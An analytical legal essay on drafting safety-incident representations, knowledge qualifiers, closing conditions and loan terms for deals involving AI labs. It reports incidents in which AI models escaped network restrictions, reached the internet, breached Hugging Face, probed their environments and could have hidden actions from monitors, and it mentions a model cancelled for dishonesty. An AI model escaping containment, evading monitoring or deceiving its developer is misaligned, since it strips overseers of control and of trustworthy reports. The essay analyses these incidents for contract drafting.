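- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
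- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk, in short, is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. Of the incident categories, only deception can apply before anyone has been harmed. Amendments deliberately narrowed certain categories to incidents that result in harm, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

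OpenAI's pause in the autumn of 2026 is a good test of the term. On September 20, a research model in training that was supposed to have no live internet access found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It resumed on October 1 after strengthening its containment, according to an OpenAI post quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026).

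This was serious enough for OpenAI to stop its most important work for eleven days, but it was probably not a critical safety incident. Nobody was hurt and nobody took the weights. Only the deception category might fit, and OpenAI's monitors caught the model quickly. A buyer could argue that the escape showed a greater risk of catastrophe, but that would be hard to prove because the model was asking a chatbot for help with a search task.

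The Hugging Face breach is harder to classify. A seller would argue that it happened during a test, and the buyer would reply that the test was designed to draw out hacking skills, not an escape from OpenAI's own controls. They would then have to argue about whether the model had deceived anyone and whether the breach demonstrated a greater catastrophic risk, which both sides should want to avoid doing in court.

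The statutory term is also weak for smaller companies because it applies only to a "frontier model", meaning one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later training. If the example lab's models fall below that threshold, the lab could truthfully sign "no critical safety incident has occurred" after almost any disaster. The threshold may also change, because California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition. Torys suggests that sellers limit references to laws to those in force at the time. A contract that borrows the term should do the same by copying the statutory text into an annex.

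The statute determines what a developer must report to the state, usually within 15 days. A legislature may reasonably want to hear only about the worst events, but a buyer setting a price needs to know about near misses too.

OpenAI's own reporting framework, published on September 16, defines misalignment far more broadly, as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Almost any mistake might qualify. That works for OpenAI because the framework lets staff decide which cases to publish, but a seller who warranted that no misalignment had occurred under this definition would be in breach at once.

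The length of the list depends heavily on the definition chosen. OpenAI published six reports under its framework, and California counts 80 incidents in its lawsuit. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). These figures count different things, and under the statutory term the number might be zero.

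The example lab and its buyer could settle on something in between:

> "Safety Incident" means an event in which a Company Model, whether held by the Company or a contractor, (a) gained access to a network, account or computer system that the Company had not authorised it to use; (b) hid its actions from the Company's monitoring; or (c) gave a person outside the Company non-public instructions for making a biological weapon.

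Part (a) covers an event like the one on September 20 without requiring proof of harm. The reference to contractors matters because outside firms run many tests. On July 29, 2026, the evaluation company Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had reached the public internet from a misconfigured test environment, and that the name of a fictional target matched a real website. Without the reference to contractors, a seller could argue that such an incident was the contractor's, not its own. The exception for public information in part (c) follows California's law, which excludes a model's output from catastrophic risk if people could find substantially the same information somewhere other than in another such model.

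The buyer now bears the risk of every other kind of failure. Even if the model has been giving customers dangerous medical advice, this statement is still true.

### What the company knows

The lab's lawyers then add a few words at the front:

> To the Company's Knowledge, no Safety Incident has occurred.

The buyer now bears the risk of incidents that the lab has missed, which may be the most expensive change for an AI company. AI developers have often disclosed breakouts weeks or months after they happened, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them, according to Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

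How much risk moves depends on the definition of "Knowledge". Actual knowledge covers only what certain named people are aware of, while constructive knowledge adds what they would know after making inquiries. In Fasken's study, 80% of acquisitions overall used a constructive definition, but only 37.5% of those involving venture-backed and high-growth technology companies did. The example lab probably belongs in the second group, so its buyer should expect resistance to a constructive definition. Yet for safety, that definition seems more important at a young company, which is less likely to have told its executives about everything its models have done.

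The choice of people matters as much as the standard. At OpenAI, researchers report possible incidents to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. If the example lab works the same way, a contract that names only the chief executive and the finance chief leaves out the people most likely to know about an incident. The buyer should add the heads of safety, security and monitoring.

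The September breakout shows how knowledge spreads through a company. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that an AI monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a human responder began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human acknowledged the alert.

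Now suppose the same thing happens at the example lab on the day it signs, and the parties sign after the software raises the alert but before anyone reads it. Fasken thinks that under a simple actual-knowledge definition, an issue flagged only by the company's AI is not known, because the named people never became aware of it. Under a constructive definition the answer is less clear, because the named people arguably could have discovered anything the seller's AI discovered. Fasken mainly discusses AI tools that sellers use to answer a buyer's questions and draft schedules, but its reasoning applies at least as well to software built solely to watch for incidents.

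There is a good argument against counting every alert as knowledge. Fasken notes that AI tends to misidentify, exaggerate and overproduce problems. Even a good monitor can raise thousands of false alarms, and it would be odd to hold that the chief executive knew about all of them. But if alerts never count, a seller does better by leaving them unread. A compromise might look like this:

> "Knowledge of the Company" means what the people listed in Annex C know, and what each would know after reasonable inquiry. They are treated as knowing of any matter that the Company's monitoring system rated top priority more than five days before the date of this Agreement, whether or not anyone had read the alert.

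The lab then has five days to investigate serious alerts, and a strong reason to do so. The buyer should also require the lab to keep the monitor's settings unchanged during negotiations, because otherwise the lab could limit what it knows by making the monitor less sensitive.

"Reasonable inquiry" remains vague, and better tools are changing what it might include. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has described working through "petabytes of agent activity logs", which no named person could read but software can search. Business Today reports that when OpenAI replayed the recorded Hugging Face activity through its newer monitoring system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. A buyer could argue that a lab which owns such a tool and has not run it over last year's logs has not made a reasonable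 inquiry. The lab could reply that searching everything would cost too much and produce mostly noise. It would be better for the agreement to list the logs the lab must search and the tool it must use.

Our statement does not cover warning signs. Axios reported that OpenAI saw some of these weeks before the Hugging Face breach, when agents in one training run increasingly learned to probe and exploit parts of their environment. A lab that signed our statement at that stage would have been telling the truth, since knowing that an incident is likely is different from knowing that one has occurred. A buyer who wants to cover warning signs needs to add words such as "and the Company knows of no facts that would reasonably be expected to lead to a Safety Incident".

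### How serious, and how far back

One more word makes the statement much easier to sign:

> To the Company's Knowledge, no material Safety Incident has occurred.

Small incidents are now the buyer's risk, and the parties may well disagree about what "small" means. Contracts use several grades of seriousness. In *Akorn*, the court treated "in all material respects" as screening out trivial faults, a much lower bar than a material adverse effect. Some sellers get the higher bar, and some get both. One clause in the Law Insider collection, drafted for a listed company, states that to the company's knowledge there have been no breaches of its AI "that resulted in a Material Adverse Effect". That statement would be false only if an incident gravely damaged the whole business and the right people knew about it. The same clause promises compliance with the law "in all material respects" but excludes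 failures that would not amount to a material adverse effect, so the milder qualifier adds almost nothing.

Financial loss is also a poor measure of how serious a safety incident is. A model that escapes from its test environment and does nothing harmful may cost the lab only a few days of engineering time. OpenAI called the September incident "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones, but also an important signal, because it was the first since the company had tightened security after the Hugging Face incident. A buyer would want to know about it for the same reason. The contract could instead define a material incident by something both sides can check, such as whether it made the lab stop a training run, delay a release or call a meeting of its safety committee at the time.

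The seller's next request is a time limit, called a look-back period:

> To the Company's Knowledge, no material Safety Incident has occurred since December 1, 2025.

If a contract signed on December 1, 2026 has a one-year lookback, the buyer takes the risk of anything that happened before December 1, 2025. Sellers can fairly argue for this limit because old records are patchy and the models involved may have been retired. But one year is short given how slowly incidents come to light. The earliest of the six cases OpenAI published in September 2026 dated from October 2025, so a seller with a similar history could leave that case out of its disclosures.

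The buyer can improve on a simple date in two ways. The look-back period can cover incidents that the lab discovered in the past year as well as those that happened in it. It can also extend to the earlier models from which the current one was developed. If Model 4.2 was developed from a base model that the lab trained in 2024, the look-back for that family should start in 2024, since later versions may have inherited whatever caused an earlier incident.

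### The schedule

Finally, the lab adds its exceptions:

> Except as listed in Schedule 3.14, to the Company's Knowledge, no material Safety Incident has occurred since December 1, 2025.

The buyer bears the risk of whatever is on the list, and the seller keeps the risk of known, material incidents that it left off. The schedule is also where the buyer learns the most, because the lab has a financial reason to be thorough. A vague entry spoils this. "The Company's models may from time to time behave unexpectedly" would excuse almost anything. If the example lab had been through an event like OpenAI's in September, a fair entry might read:

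> Item 4. On September 20, 2026, a research model in training gained limited internet access through a gap in the Company's network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. Staff stopped the run that day. The Company closed the gap and resumed training on October 1. It has found no harm to anyone outside the Company.

OpenAI's framework is a useful guide to what a disclosure schedule entry should contain. Its investigators assess what happened, what they still don't know and whether the event affected anyone outside the company. The unknowns matter in a sale because some investigations may be unfinished at signing. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, but sets no timetable for complex ones, which are likely to include the worst. A lab with a complex investigation still under way should list it as open,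 and the buyer may prefer an indemnity covering the findings.

English sellers usually put their exceptions in a separate disclosure letter, and the contract commonly requires them to disclose each matter "fairly", with enough detail for the buyer to judge its importance. American contracts often lack an equivalent requirement, so the buyer should add one.

Some disclosure schedule entries are dangerous to write out in full, because an account of an incident might explain how to get around the lab's filters or reveal an unrepaired flaw in another company's software. Altman has said that when OpenAI's agents find vulnerabilities in other companies, those companies will decide whether to disclose them. Under California's law, developers may black out passages in the safety documents they must publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, but they must describe what kind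 of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The parties to a sale could do the same and give the full version only to a few of the buyer's specialists.

The buyer cannot get the same information from the state, because California exempts incident reports from its public records law. The public usually won't see the schedule either, because American securities rules let companies leave most schedules out of the contracts they file. Outsiders may therefore read a reassuring statement without its exceptions.

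### Whether the buyer has anything left

The buyer's lawyers may object that so many conditions make the statement nearly worthless. Suppose that in June 2026 one of the lab's research models gets out of its test environment and copies files from another company's server. A night-shift engineer mistakes the monitoring alert for a false alarm, closes it and tells nobody. The sale goes through in January 2027, and in March the other company sues the lab for $30 million. If the contract said flatly that no Safety Incident had occurred, the sellers would be in breach. With an actual-knowledge qualifier, the statement is true because none of the named people had heard of the incident, so the buyer's new subsidiary has to deal with the claim alone.

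One common reply from buyers is a materiality scrape, which keeps the word "material" in the statement but ignores it when counting losses, and sometimes also when deciding whether the statement was false. Suppose the lab had one material incident that cost $5 million and ten small ones that cost $300,000 each, and left all of them out of the schedule. Without a scrape, the buyer can claim $5 million. If the scrape applies only to losses, the buyer must still show that something material happened, but can then argue for the full $8 million. If it also applies to whether the statement was false, the buyer could recover the $3 million for the small incidents even if the large one had never happened.

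Under the broader scrape, the word "material" no longer protects the seller from claims, so a sensible seller lists its small incidents too, and the buyer may welcome the much fuller schedule. The scrape would not help with the $30 million lawsuit, though, because the obstacle there is knowledge.

A duty to inquire might have uncovered the June incident, depending on what inquiry the contract requires. If it requires only "reasonable inquiry", the sellers will say that the head of safety asked the head of monitoring, who knew nothing either. If it required the lab to reread every top-priority alert that staff closed in the past year, someone would probably have found the incident. This review takes modest effort and also helps the sellers, who learn about the problem while they can still disclose it in the schedule.

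The buyer can also ask for an unqualified statement about process instead of a hedged one about outcomes. Mayer Brown suggests a statement that the target has adopted and implemented written policies, procedures and logs, based on "commercially reasonable" AI governance frameworks that address risk management, monitoring, safety and other areas. This is a start, but a lab could satisfy it with written policies alone. Specific facts are more useful. According to ITPro, OpenAI's new assessors may get access to model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the evaluation. A lab that had given assessors this kind of access could say so without any qualifier.

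Even flat statements need careful wording, as the September breakout shows. OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Imagine that a seller in OpenAI's position had warranted the following:

| Statement | Was it true on September 20? |
|---|---|
| "Models in training cannot reach the live internet." | No |
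| "The Company's monitoring flags a model in training that reaches the live internet." | Yes, on this occasion, within 15 minutes |
| "A training run stops automatically after such an alert." | No |
| "A member of staff reviews such alerts." | Yes |

The two false statements describe what a control achieves, so they are outcome statements on a smaller scale. A buyer would also want them most. Even the statement about monitoring is riskier than it looks. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to the Straits Times report. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. A seller in that position could warrant that it had made the repairs, but not that anyone outside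 the company had confirmed them.

In the June example, a statement that staff review every top-priority alert would not have helped the buyer, because the engineer did review the alert, but badly. This stricter version might have helped: "For every top-priority alert, a second member of staff has checked the decision to close it, and the Company has a written record of the reasons." If the lab didn't already work that way, it could not sign this, and the buyer would find out before signing, when the sellers asked to remove the sentence.

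## What buyers of AI companies obtain

The example lab's buyer is negotiating over monitoring alerts and which employees count as knowing about them. Buyers in real deals have accepted much less. In three 2026 merger agreements with an AI company on one side, none of the AI clauses covers how a model behaves.

### Three signed agreements

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, was the buyer in two of the deals. In January it agreed to acquire xAI, Musk's AI developer, under its *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026). In June it agreed to pay $60 billion in shares for Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, under a contract attached to its *Form 8-K* (2026). Between those two deals, JFB Construction Holdings, a listed property developer, agreed to merge with XTEND, a defence company built around an AI operating system for robots. JFB Construction Holdings (2026) put the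 implied value at $1.5 billion. Law Insider's *Common use of Generative AI Clause in Contracts* includes the AI clause from that merger agreement.

| Subject | What Cursor stated | What XTEND stated | What xAI stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI laws | It has complied since January 2023 | Its AI complies, apart from failures too small to cause a material adverse effect | Nothing |
| Ownership | It has not used AI in a way that would materially weaken its rights in important intellectual property | Much the same, with the same exception | Nothing |
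| AI policies | It has kept and enforced policies on responsible AI, transparency, bias and management oversight, apart from immaterial lapses | It follows "industry best practices", including transparency where appropriate | Nothing |
| Testing | Nothing | It regularly tests its AI "for accuracy and reliability" | Nothing |
| Harmful outputs | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Cursor's statement about policies is the most detailed of these, but a company could keep every one of those policies and still sell a dangerous model. Cursor's statement that it had complied with its "AI Requirements" is more useful, because the definition of that term includes the company's own written policies as well as laws, binding industry standards and contracts. If a lab's published policy committed it to testing every model for weapons knowledge before release, and the lab skipped the test once, the same statement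 from that lab would be false. This is the nearest thing to a safety representation in the three agreements, but how much it protects the buyer depends on how strict the target's written policies are, and a vague policy gives almost no protection.

A clause that does not mention AI may protect SpaceX even better. Cursor stated that it had no material undisclosed liabilities, "known or unknown", and that no existing circumstances could reasonably be expected to lead to one. If Cursor's product had a flaw that was likely to cause large lawsuits, that statement would be false even if nobody at Cursor had noticed the flaw. Most safety statements that lawyers draft from scratch have a knowledge qualifier, so they would not cover a flaw the company had not noticed.

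XTEND's vague statement about testing has no materiality qualifier, and "accuracy and reliability" comes close to safety for a defence robot. But the drafters do not seem to have had robots in mind. According to Law Insider, the property developer gave nearly the same statement about its own AI tools, which suggests that both clauses came from a template.

The xAI agreement is the strangest. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that some countries had recently blocked xAI's chatbot, Grok, for producing sexualised deepfake images of women. Yet xAI made statements only about its corporate existence, share capital and authority to sign, and SpaceX acknowledged that it had relied on nothing else. This is probably because Musk ran both companies and signed for xAI, so SpaceX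 had little reason to ask for promises about a business its chief executive already knew. The agreement is therefore weak evidence of what an independent buyer could get.

### Where the advice runs ahead

Law firms tell buyers to ask for more than this, especially about past problems. The law firm Wachtell's list, relayed in *Acquisition Agreements*, includes a statement that the target's use of AI "has not resulted in adverse consequences, claims, or investigations". Without qualifiers, "adverse consequences" would cover almost any harmful answer a chatbot had ever given, so a seller with millions of users could not sign it. Haynes Boone's *Addressing AI Risks in Merger and Acquisition Transactions* (2026) has a more practical sample clause, in which the target gives the buyer an inventory of its important AI systems, with the purpose, training data and known incidents of each. Cursor gave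 a statement about data breaches, but neither it nor XTEND gave one about AI incidents.

Haynes Boone also suggests a covenant that would stop the target, between signing and closing, from deploying a new AI system or materially changing an existing one without the buyer's consent. That would suit a shoe retailer that uses AI to set prices, but an AI lab may update its model every few weeks, and some updates fix safety problems. The example lab would need an exception for urgent fixes, perhaps with a duty to tell the buyer within a day.

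The law firm Haynes Boone calls a broad statement about AI use "frequently the wrong tool" when the target's value lies in its own AI. It prefers statements about who owns the models, where the training data came from and how well the company protects the models. Torys wants statements tailored to the sector. Morrison Foerster's *M&A Annual Review 2025* reports that buyers are already tailoring statements to AI use and now commonly ask about risk assessments and bias audits.

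Lawyers recommend broader terms on incidents, inventories and records than signed agreements contain. But most of their advice is as thin as the contracts on how a model will behave when someone tries to misuse it. This may be partly because the lawyers who write these lists mostly advise buyers of ordinary companies that use AI, and few have handled the sale of a frontier lab.

### Why small breaches rarely release a buyer

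Suppose SpaceX had discovered before closing that one of Cursor's AI statements was false. Whether it could refuse to close depended on the bring-down, and SpaceX and Cursor set a different bar for different statements:

- Cursor's statement about its share capital had to be exactly right, apart from trivial errors.
- Its statement that it owed no fees to bankers or brokers had to be right in all material respects.
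- Its AI statements could be wrong, unless the error had caused, or would reasonably be expected to cause, a material adverse effect on the whole company.

An undisclosed banker's fee would therefore have let SpaceX leave the deal more easily than a false statement about AI. Deals usually treat statements about a target's business as the last bullet describes. A large company will almost always have made some mistake in dozens of pages of statements, and if any mistake released the buyer, it could leave whenever the price began to look high. Meanwhile, the seller has stopped talking to other bidders, and its staff and customers know that it is for sale.

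The contract also gave Cursor 30 days to cure a breach after notice from SpaceX, and a developer can often patch a model faster. The definition of a material adverse effect excluded new laws and changes that affected the whole industry, unless they harmed Cursor disproportionately. If somebody had published a trick that defeated every company's safeguards, the harm to Cursor would probably not have counted as a material adverse effect. The definition also excluded any damage the deal did to Cursor's relations with its "model partners". If SpaceX had wrongly refused to close, Cursor could have ended the agreement and, in most circumstances, collected $10 billion.

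SpaceX had one exit that avoided this test. It could leave the deal if it terminated a separate computing contract with Cursor over a serious breach defined in that contract. A buyer that also supplies the target's computing power may find its best safety terms in the computing contract.

The xAI agreement, by contrast, required all of xAI's statements to be true in all material respects, a much stricter standard, but none of the statements concerned its models. Even under this standard, the parties could terminate the agreement only by mutual consent.

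### Akorn and its lesson for safety

Delaware courts require the buyer to prove a material adverse effect, meaning harm that substantially threatens the target's earning power over years rather than months. No Delaware court had released a buyer from a deal on this ground before *Akorn v. Fresenius* in 2018. Texas law governs both SpaceX agreements, so a Texas court would not be bound by *Akorn* but would probably look to it for guidance.

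Fresenius agreed in April 2017 to buy Akorn for $34 a share, or about $4.3 billion for all the equity. Later that year it received anonymous letters alleging problems with Akorn's product development and quality control. It used its right of access under the merger agreement to send in lawyers and technical experts, who found that Akorn could not show that much of the laboratory data behind its medicines was reliable. Akorn had stated that it complied with Food and Drug Administration rules, but it did not.

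The Delaware Court of Chancery then had to decide whether the falsehood was serious enough. It estimated the damage to Akorn's value at about $900 million, or 21% of $4.3 billion. The judge warned against treating any percentage as a fixed threshold, and also gave weight to how widespread the problems were and how long they would take to fix. For a company the size of Cursor, 21% would be $12.6 billion.

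Fresenius had other grounds too. Akorn's revenue fell 25% in 2017 and its operating profit turned into a loss, which the court treated as a separate material adverse effect. Akorn had also broken its promise to run the business normally until closing. The court considered the compliance failure sufficient by itself, but a buyer complaining about safety at a lab with fast-growing sales would have a less sympathetic case.

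Suppose a buyer has agreed to pay $2 billion for the example lab and learns one of these things before closing. The costs are invented.

| What comes to light | Loss of value | Share of price | Can the buyer leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published trick defeats the model's refusals, and the lab updates its filters in two weeks | $4 million | 0.2% | Almost certainly not |
| The lab withdraws the model for four months and retrains it | $120 million | 6% | Probably not |
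| Staff made up safety test results for years, and big customers refuse every model until an outsider has retested them all | $500 million | 25% | Probably |

The last row is the closest match to Akorn, even though it involves no bad answer from a model, because Akorn's central problem was that nobody could trust its records. This helps a buyer, since a lab can safely state that its test records are genuine and complete. If the records prove false, the damage may also spread to every product the lab has tested.

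The speed of the AI industry complicates the comparison. A court that thinks in years might consider a four-month withdrawal temporary. But a four-month-old model can already be out of date, so customers who leave may never come back. The buyer would need evidence of that from the lab's own sales figures. OpenAI's eleven-day pause in the autumn of 2026 would fall far short of the standard on either view.

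Falsified records do not always release a buyer from a deal. In *Channel Medsystems v. Boston Scientific* (2019), an executive at a medical device company had falsified documents, some of which went into the company's application for regulatory approval. Boston Scientific tried to cancel its purchase of the company. The company redid the affected work, the regulator approved the device, and the Delaware Court of Chancery ordered Boston Scientific to complete the deal. An AI lab would rely on this case to hold a buyer to a deal if it discovered that test results had been invented, reran the tests and got good scores.

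A buyer who wants an easier exit has to negotiate for it. The example lab's buyer could ask to move the safety statements into the same group as Cursor's statement about bankers' fees, so that they must be true in all material respects. The lab's sellers would object that an outsider could publish a new jailbreak the day before closing and give the buyer an excuse to reopen the price. A reasonable compromise is to apply the stricter test only to facts the lab controls, such as the honesty of its records, and to require statements about the model's performance to be true only on the day of signing.

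### Testing before closing

In Bloomberg Law's *AI's Risks to M&A Deals Require Early Planning and Model Testing* (2026), three lawyers at Quarles & Brady argue that statements and damages are the wrong approach. They say buyers have wrongly carried over an assumption from ordinary software, that the new owner can repair defects after closing and the seller can pay for the work. If a developer trained its model on data it had no right to use, the buyer may have to retrain from scratch or stop using the model, and compensation would come too late. The lawyers advise buyers to make verification a condition of closing, and report that some buyers are negotiating "technical walk rights", which let them terminate if an audit cannot establish where a model came from.

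Their main example does not quite support their argument. Anthropic settled a lawsuit over its use of copyrighted books for about $1.5 billion and agreed to destroy the infringing datasets, but it kept its models. Money resolved the problem in that case, so an indemnity of that size would have protected an acquirer.

The argument also concerns a model's lineage, and bad behaviour is often easier to repair than defective title. A developer can add filters or retrain the model, and OpenAI hoped to build later models on the same base as the one it cancelled for dishonesty. A fault that nobody can locate, such as a hidden aim that survives retraining, is harder to repair and would leave the buyer with a model it could not responsibly sell. But a test before closing might also miss such a fault. In the auditing experiment described earlier, the team with only a customer's access failed to find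 the hidden aim.

There is a simpler reason to test before closing, which the lawyers do not give. In both SpaceX agreements, the target's statements expired at closing, so SpaceX had no claim afterward over a false statement about Cursor's AI, except for fraud, even if money could have repaired the damage. A buyer on those terms has to find a problem before closing to be able to act on it under the agreement.

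The best time to test is before signing, when the buyer can still lower its price or leave for any reason, though that period may be short. Cursor and SpaceX signed a confidentiality agreement on April 6, 2026, and an option agreement, which fixed the date of Cursor's statements, on April 19. Thirteen days is enough to run a prepared set of tests on a model, but not for an assessment as long as Apollo's, whose assessors are due to spend four months inside OpenAI.

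After signing, a buyer needs a contractual right to test. SpaceX obtained reasonable access to Cursor's staff and records, and a right to copies of "existing" information. This allowed it to read old test reports but gave it no clear right to demand new tests. One closing condition required Cursor to complete actions listed in an annex that SpaceX did not file, so the parties may have privately agreed on some technical check.

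A right to test is also of little use unless the buyer can terminate the deal if the model fails, and the parties must agree in advance on what counts as failure. The example lab could reuse the specification it was considering earlier and let the buyer terminate if the model complies with more than six of the 3,000 requests. If the model's true failure rate is 0.1%, allowing one retest after a failed test cuts the lab's chance of losing a $2 billion sale through bad luck from about 3% to roughly one in 900. The retest adds little risk for the buyer, because a model with a true failure rate of 0.5% would pass at least one of the two tests only about 1.5% of the time.

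Sellers will worry about giving their model to a buyer that may be a competitor and may never complete the deal, and competition law limits what rivals can share before a merger. Having an outside tester evaluate the model on the seller's own computers addresses most of these problems, because the buyer would see the score and the failures but not the weights.

### Licence-and-hire deals

Some buyers avoid acquiring the company. *The company is not the capability* (Obhan and Chimni, 2026) describes how Google paid a reported $2.4 billion in July 2025 to hire the chief executive and leading researchers of Windsurf, an AI coding start-up, and to take a non-exclusive licence to its technology. Days later another start-up, Cognition AI, bought what was left of Windsurf, including its intellectual property, product and brand, and most of the remaining staff.

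Competition regulators may treat such a deal as a merger anyway. Microsoft made a similar arrangement with Inflection AI in March 2024, and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that it had the power to review the arrangement, then cleared it that September. In contract law, however, the statements a party receives depend on the kind of contract it signs.

In an ordinary acquisition, the target makes statements about its whole business. In a licence, it would normally make them as the owner of the technology, mostly about its right to grant the licence. Employees who move to the licensee might confirm in their employment contracts that they are free to join and are bringing no confidential documents. Nobody in that arrangement has an obvious reason to state that the company has had no safety incidents. The licensee has less need to know because it is not taking on the company's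 past liabilities.

A buyer that licenses an AI company's technology and hires its researchers still needs safety information about the technology. If Google had planned to put a Windsurf model into its own products, it would have wanted the test records for the version it received and a list of known faults. Hiring the researchers who ran the tests helps, since they can explain what they found, but they may owe their old employer a duty of confidentiality. The licence should therefore release them from that duty for safety matters.

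The buyer of the remainder is in a more awkward position because it acquires the company's whole history, including any liability for what its models did, just after some of the people who know that history best have left. A knowledge qualifier makes this worse. If "Knowledge of the Company" means what its current executives know, a false statement may become true when the chief executive and research leaders leave. Lawyers for Cognition, or for any buyer in its position, should define the term to include what the people who left knew on their last day, and ask them for written answers about tests and incidents. The best time to get those answers is before the first deal closes, while the company can still make cooperation a condition of letting its researchers go.

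## What lenders obtain

Except in cases of fraud, SpaceX's rights over Cursor's statements expired on the day it took over the company. A lender's rights last longer. A lender may pay out a loan in stages and wait years for repayment, so the borrower's statements matter throughout the loan, and the lender can act on a false one without first proving a loss.

### From a false statement to early repayment

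Suppose the example lab arranges to borrow $400 million from a group of banks in four quarterly instalments. It states in the loan agreement that its monitoring system covers every internal use of its models with tools. This is true in January, when the lab signs and draws the first $100 million. In March an engineer switches the monitor off for one research team and forgets to switch it back on. In April the lab asks for the second instalment.

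Under SpaceX's $20 billion *Bridge Loan Credit Agreement* (2026), each request for money counts as a representation that the statements in the contract are still true in all material respects, with a few exceptions. CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026), which lets a subsidiary borrow up to $3.1 billion to buy AI chips and related equipment, has the same mechanism. So by requesting money, the example lab has just told its banks something false, probably without realising it.

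The banks can refuse to pay the second instalment, since each drawing is conditional on the statements being true. Their test is easier to meet than the one SpaceX faced over Cursor's AI statements, because SpaceX's test required a material adverse effect. One unmonitored team could well be material to a bank that specifically asked about monitoring.

The banks can also waive the problem and lend anyway. Under CoreWeave's loan, the bank acting as the group's agent waives a condition when the "Required Lenders" tell it to, which in most loans means the holders of more than half the debt. A bank that cares more about safety than the others has little power to block a waiver. If it refuses, CoreWeave's subsidiary can make it sell its share of the loan at face value plus interest, provided no event of default exists.

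The most drastic option is to treat the false statement as an event of default. Under SpaceX's loan, the banks must first give written notice, and the borrower then has 30 days to correct the statement. The example lab would switch the monitor back on within the hour. But the 30 days apply only to statements that the borrower can correct. If the lab had wrongly stated that no Safety Incident had occurred, it could not correct the statement, and the banks would have an event of default at once. In a loan, a lab should therefore be more careful with claims about its history than with claims about its present controls.

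After an event of default, a majority of the lenders can cancel the remaining instalments and demand the $100 million already lent. The borrower may then owe more than the debt itself. If CoreWeave's lenders demanded their money in the second year, the subsidiary would owe an extra 2%, or up to $62 million on the full loan.

The lab's statement was true in January and became false in March, but the lab made no new statement then. If it had not needed to borrow in April, it would not have breached the agreement. A lender who wants the monitor to stay on between drawings therefore needs a covenant.

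A false statement in a small loan agreement can also put a larger loan in default. SpaceX's loan goes into default if another lender, owed more than a set amount, gains the right to demand early repayment, even if that lender never uses it. The clause excludes certain loans for chips and data centres whose lenders can claim only on the assets they financed, unless the default would seriously harm SpaceX. A lab with a similar clause in its $400 million loan has good reason to refuse an unqualified safety statement to a firm that lends it $30 million for servers, because both loans could go into default if the statement proved false.

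In practice, lenders often prefer to renegotiate for a fee, a higher interest rate or tighter terms, because a lab that must repay its whole loan at once may collapse without repaying any of it. But lenders can also act quickly. Builder.ai, a London company that sold AI-assisted app development, collapsed in May 2025 after the lender Viola Credit took about $37 million from its bank accounts. The company's sales had turned out to be far lower than the figures it had given its creditors. The false figures concerned revenue, not safety, so the case shows only how fast a lender can act on a falsehood it considers important. How quickly a lender can act depends largely on whether it controls the borrower's accounts. CoreWeave's lenders required control agreements over the accounts that receive customers' payments.

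### Two signed loans

Neither CoreWeave's loan nor SpaceX's contains a representation about how an AI model behaves. SpaceX is the more telling case, because it had owned xAI for about a month when it signed. The statements that come closest to the subject are these:

| Subject | CoreWeave's subsidiary | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour or testing of AI models | Nothing | Nothing |
| Compliance with law | It complies, apart from failures too small to cause a material adverse effect | Much the same |
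| Written information given to lenders | Contained no material misstatement at signing | Contains no material misstatement when given |
| Serious known problems | Nothing as broad | It has disclosed every matter known to it that could reasonably be expected to cause a material adverse effect |
| Breach of important contracts | None by the subsidiary or, to its knowledge, by its customers, with a material adverse effect exception | None by SpaceX, with a similar exception |
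| Hazardous materials | No release likely to create liability, with a similar exception | Much the same, partly limited to what it knows |

CoreWeave's subsidiary makes 22 representations, on matters such as its taxes, its insurance and its title to the equipment, but none about models, because it doesn't train them. It owns chips, and customers pay to use them. Those payments go into an account from which the subsidiary first covers its running costs and the agents' fees, then interest, then the loan itself. The lenders therefore concentrated on the customer contracts, and what customers run on the machines matters to them only if it stops the payments. The subsidiary had to hand over copies of the contracts, and for some later drawings it may have to produce written confirmation, which can be an email, that the customer has accepted the new machines.

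Lenders have one indirect way to stop lending over a customer's dangerous model. The borrower can draw on the loan only if no customer contract is in default in a way that would reasonably be expected to cause a material adverse effect. Lenders could therefore refuse to lend if the model broke the terms of the customer's contract and the dispute threatened the income from it. Whether a dangerous model would break those terms depends on the service contract, such as the one between OpenAI and CoreWeave. The loan agreement omits customers' names as confidential.

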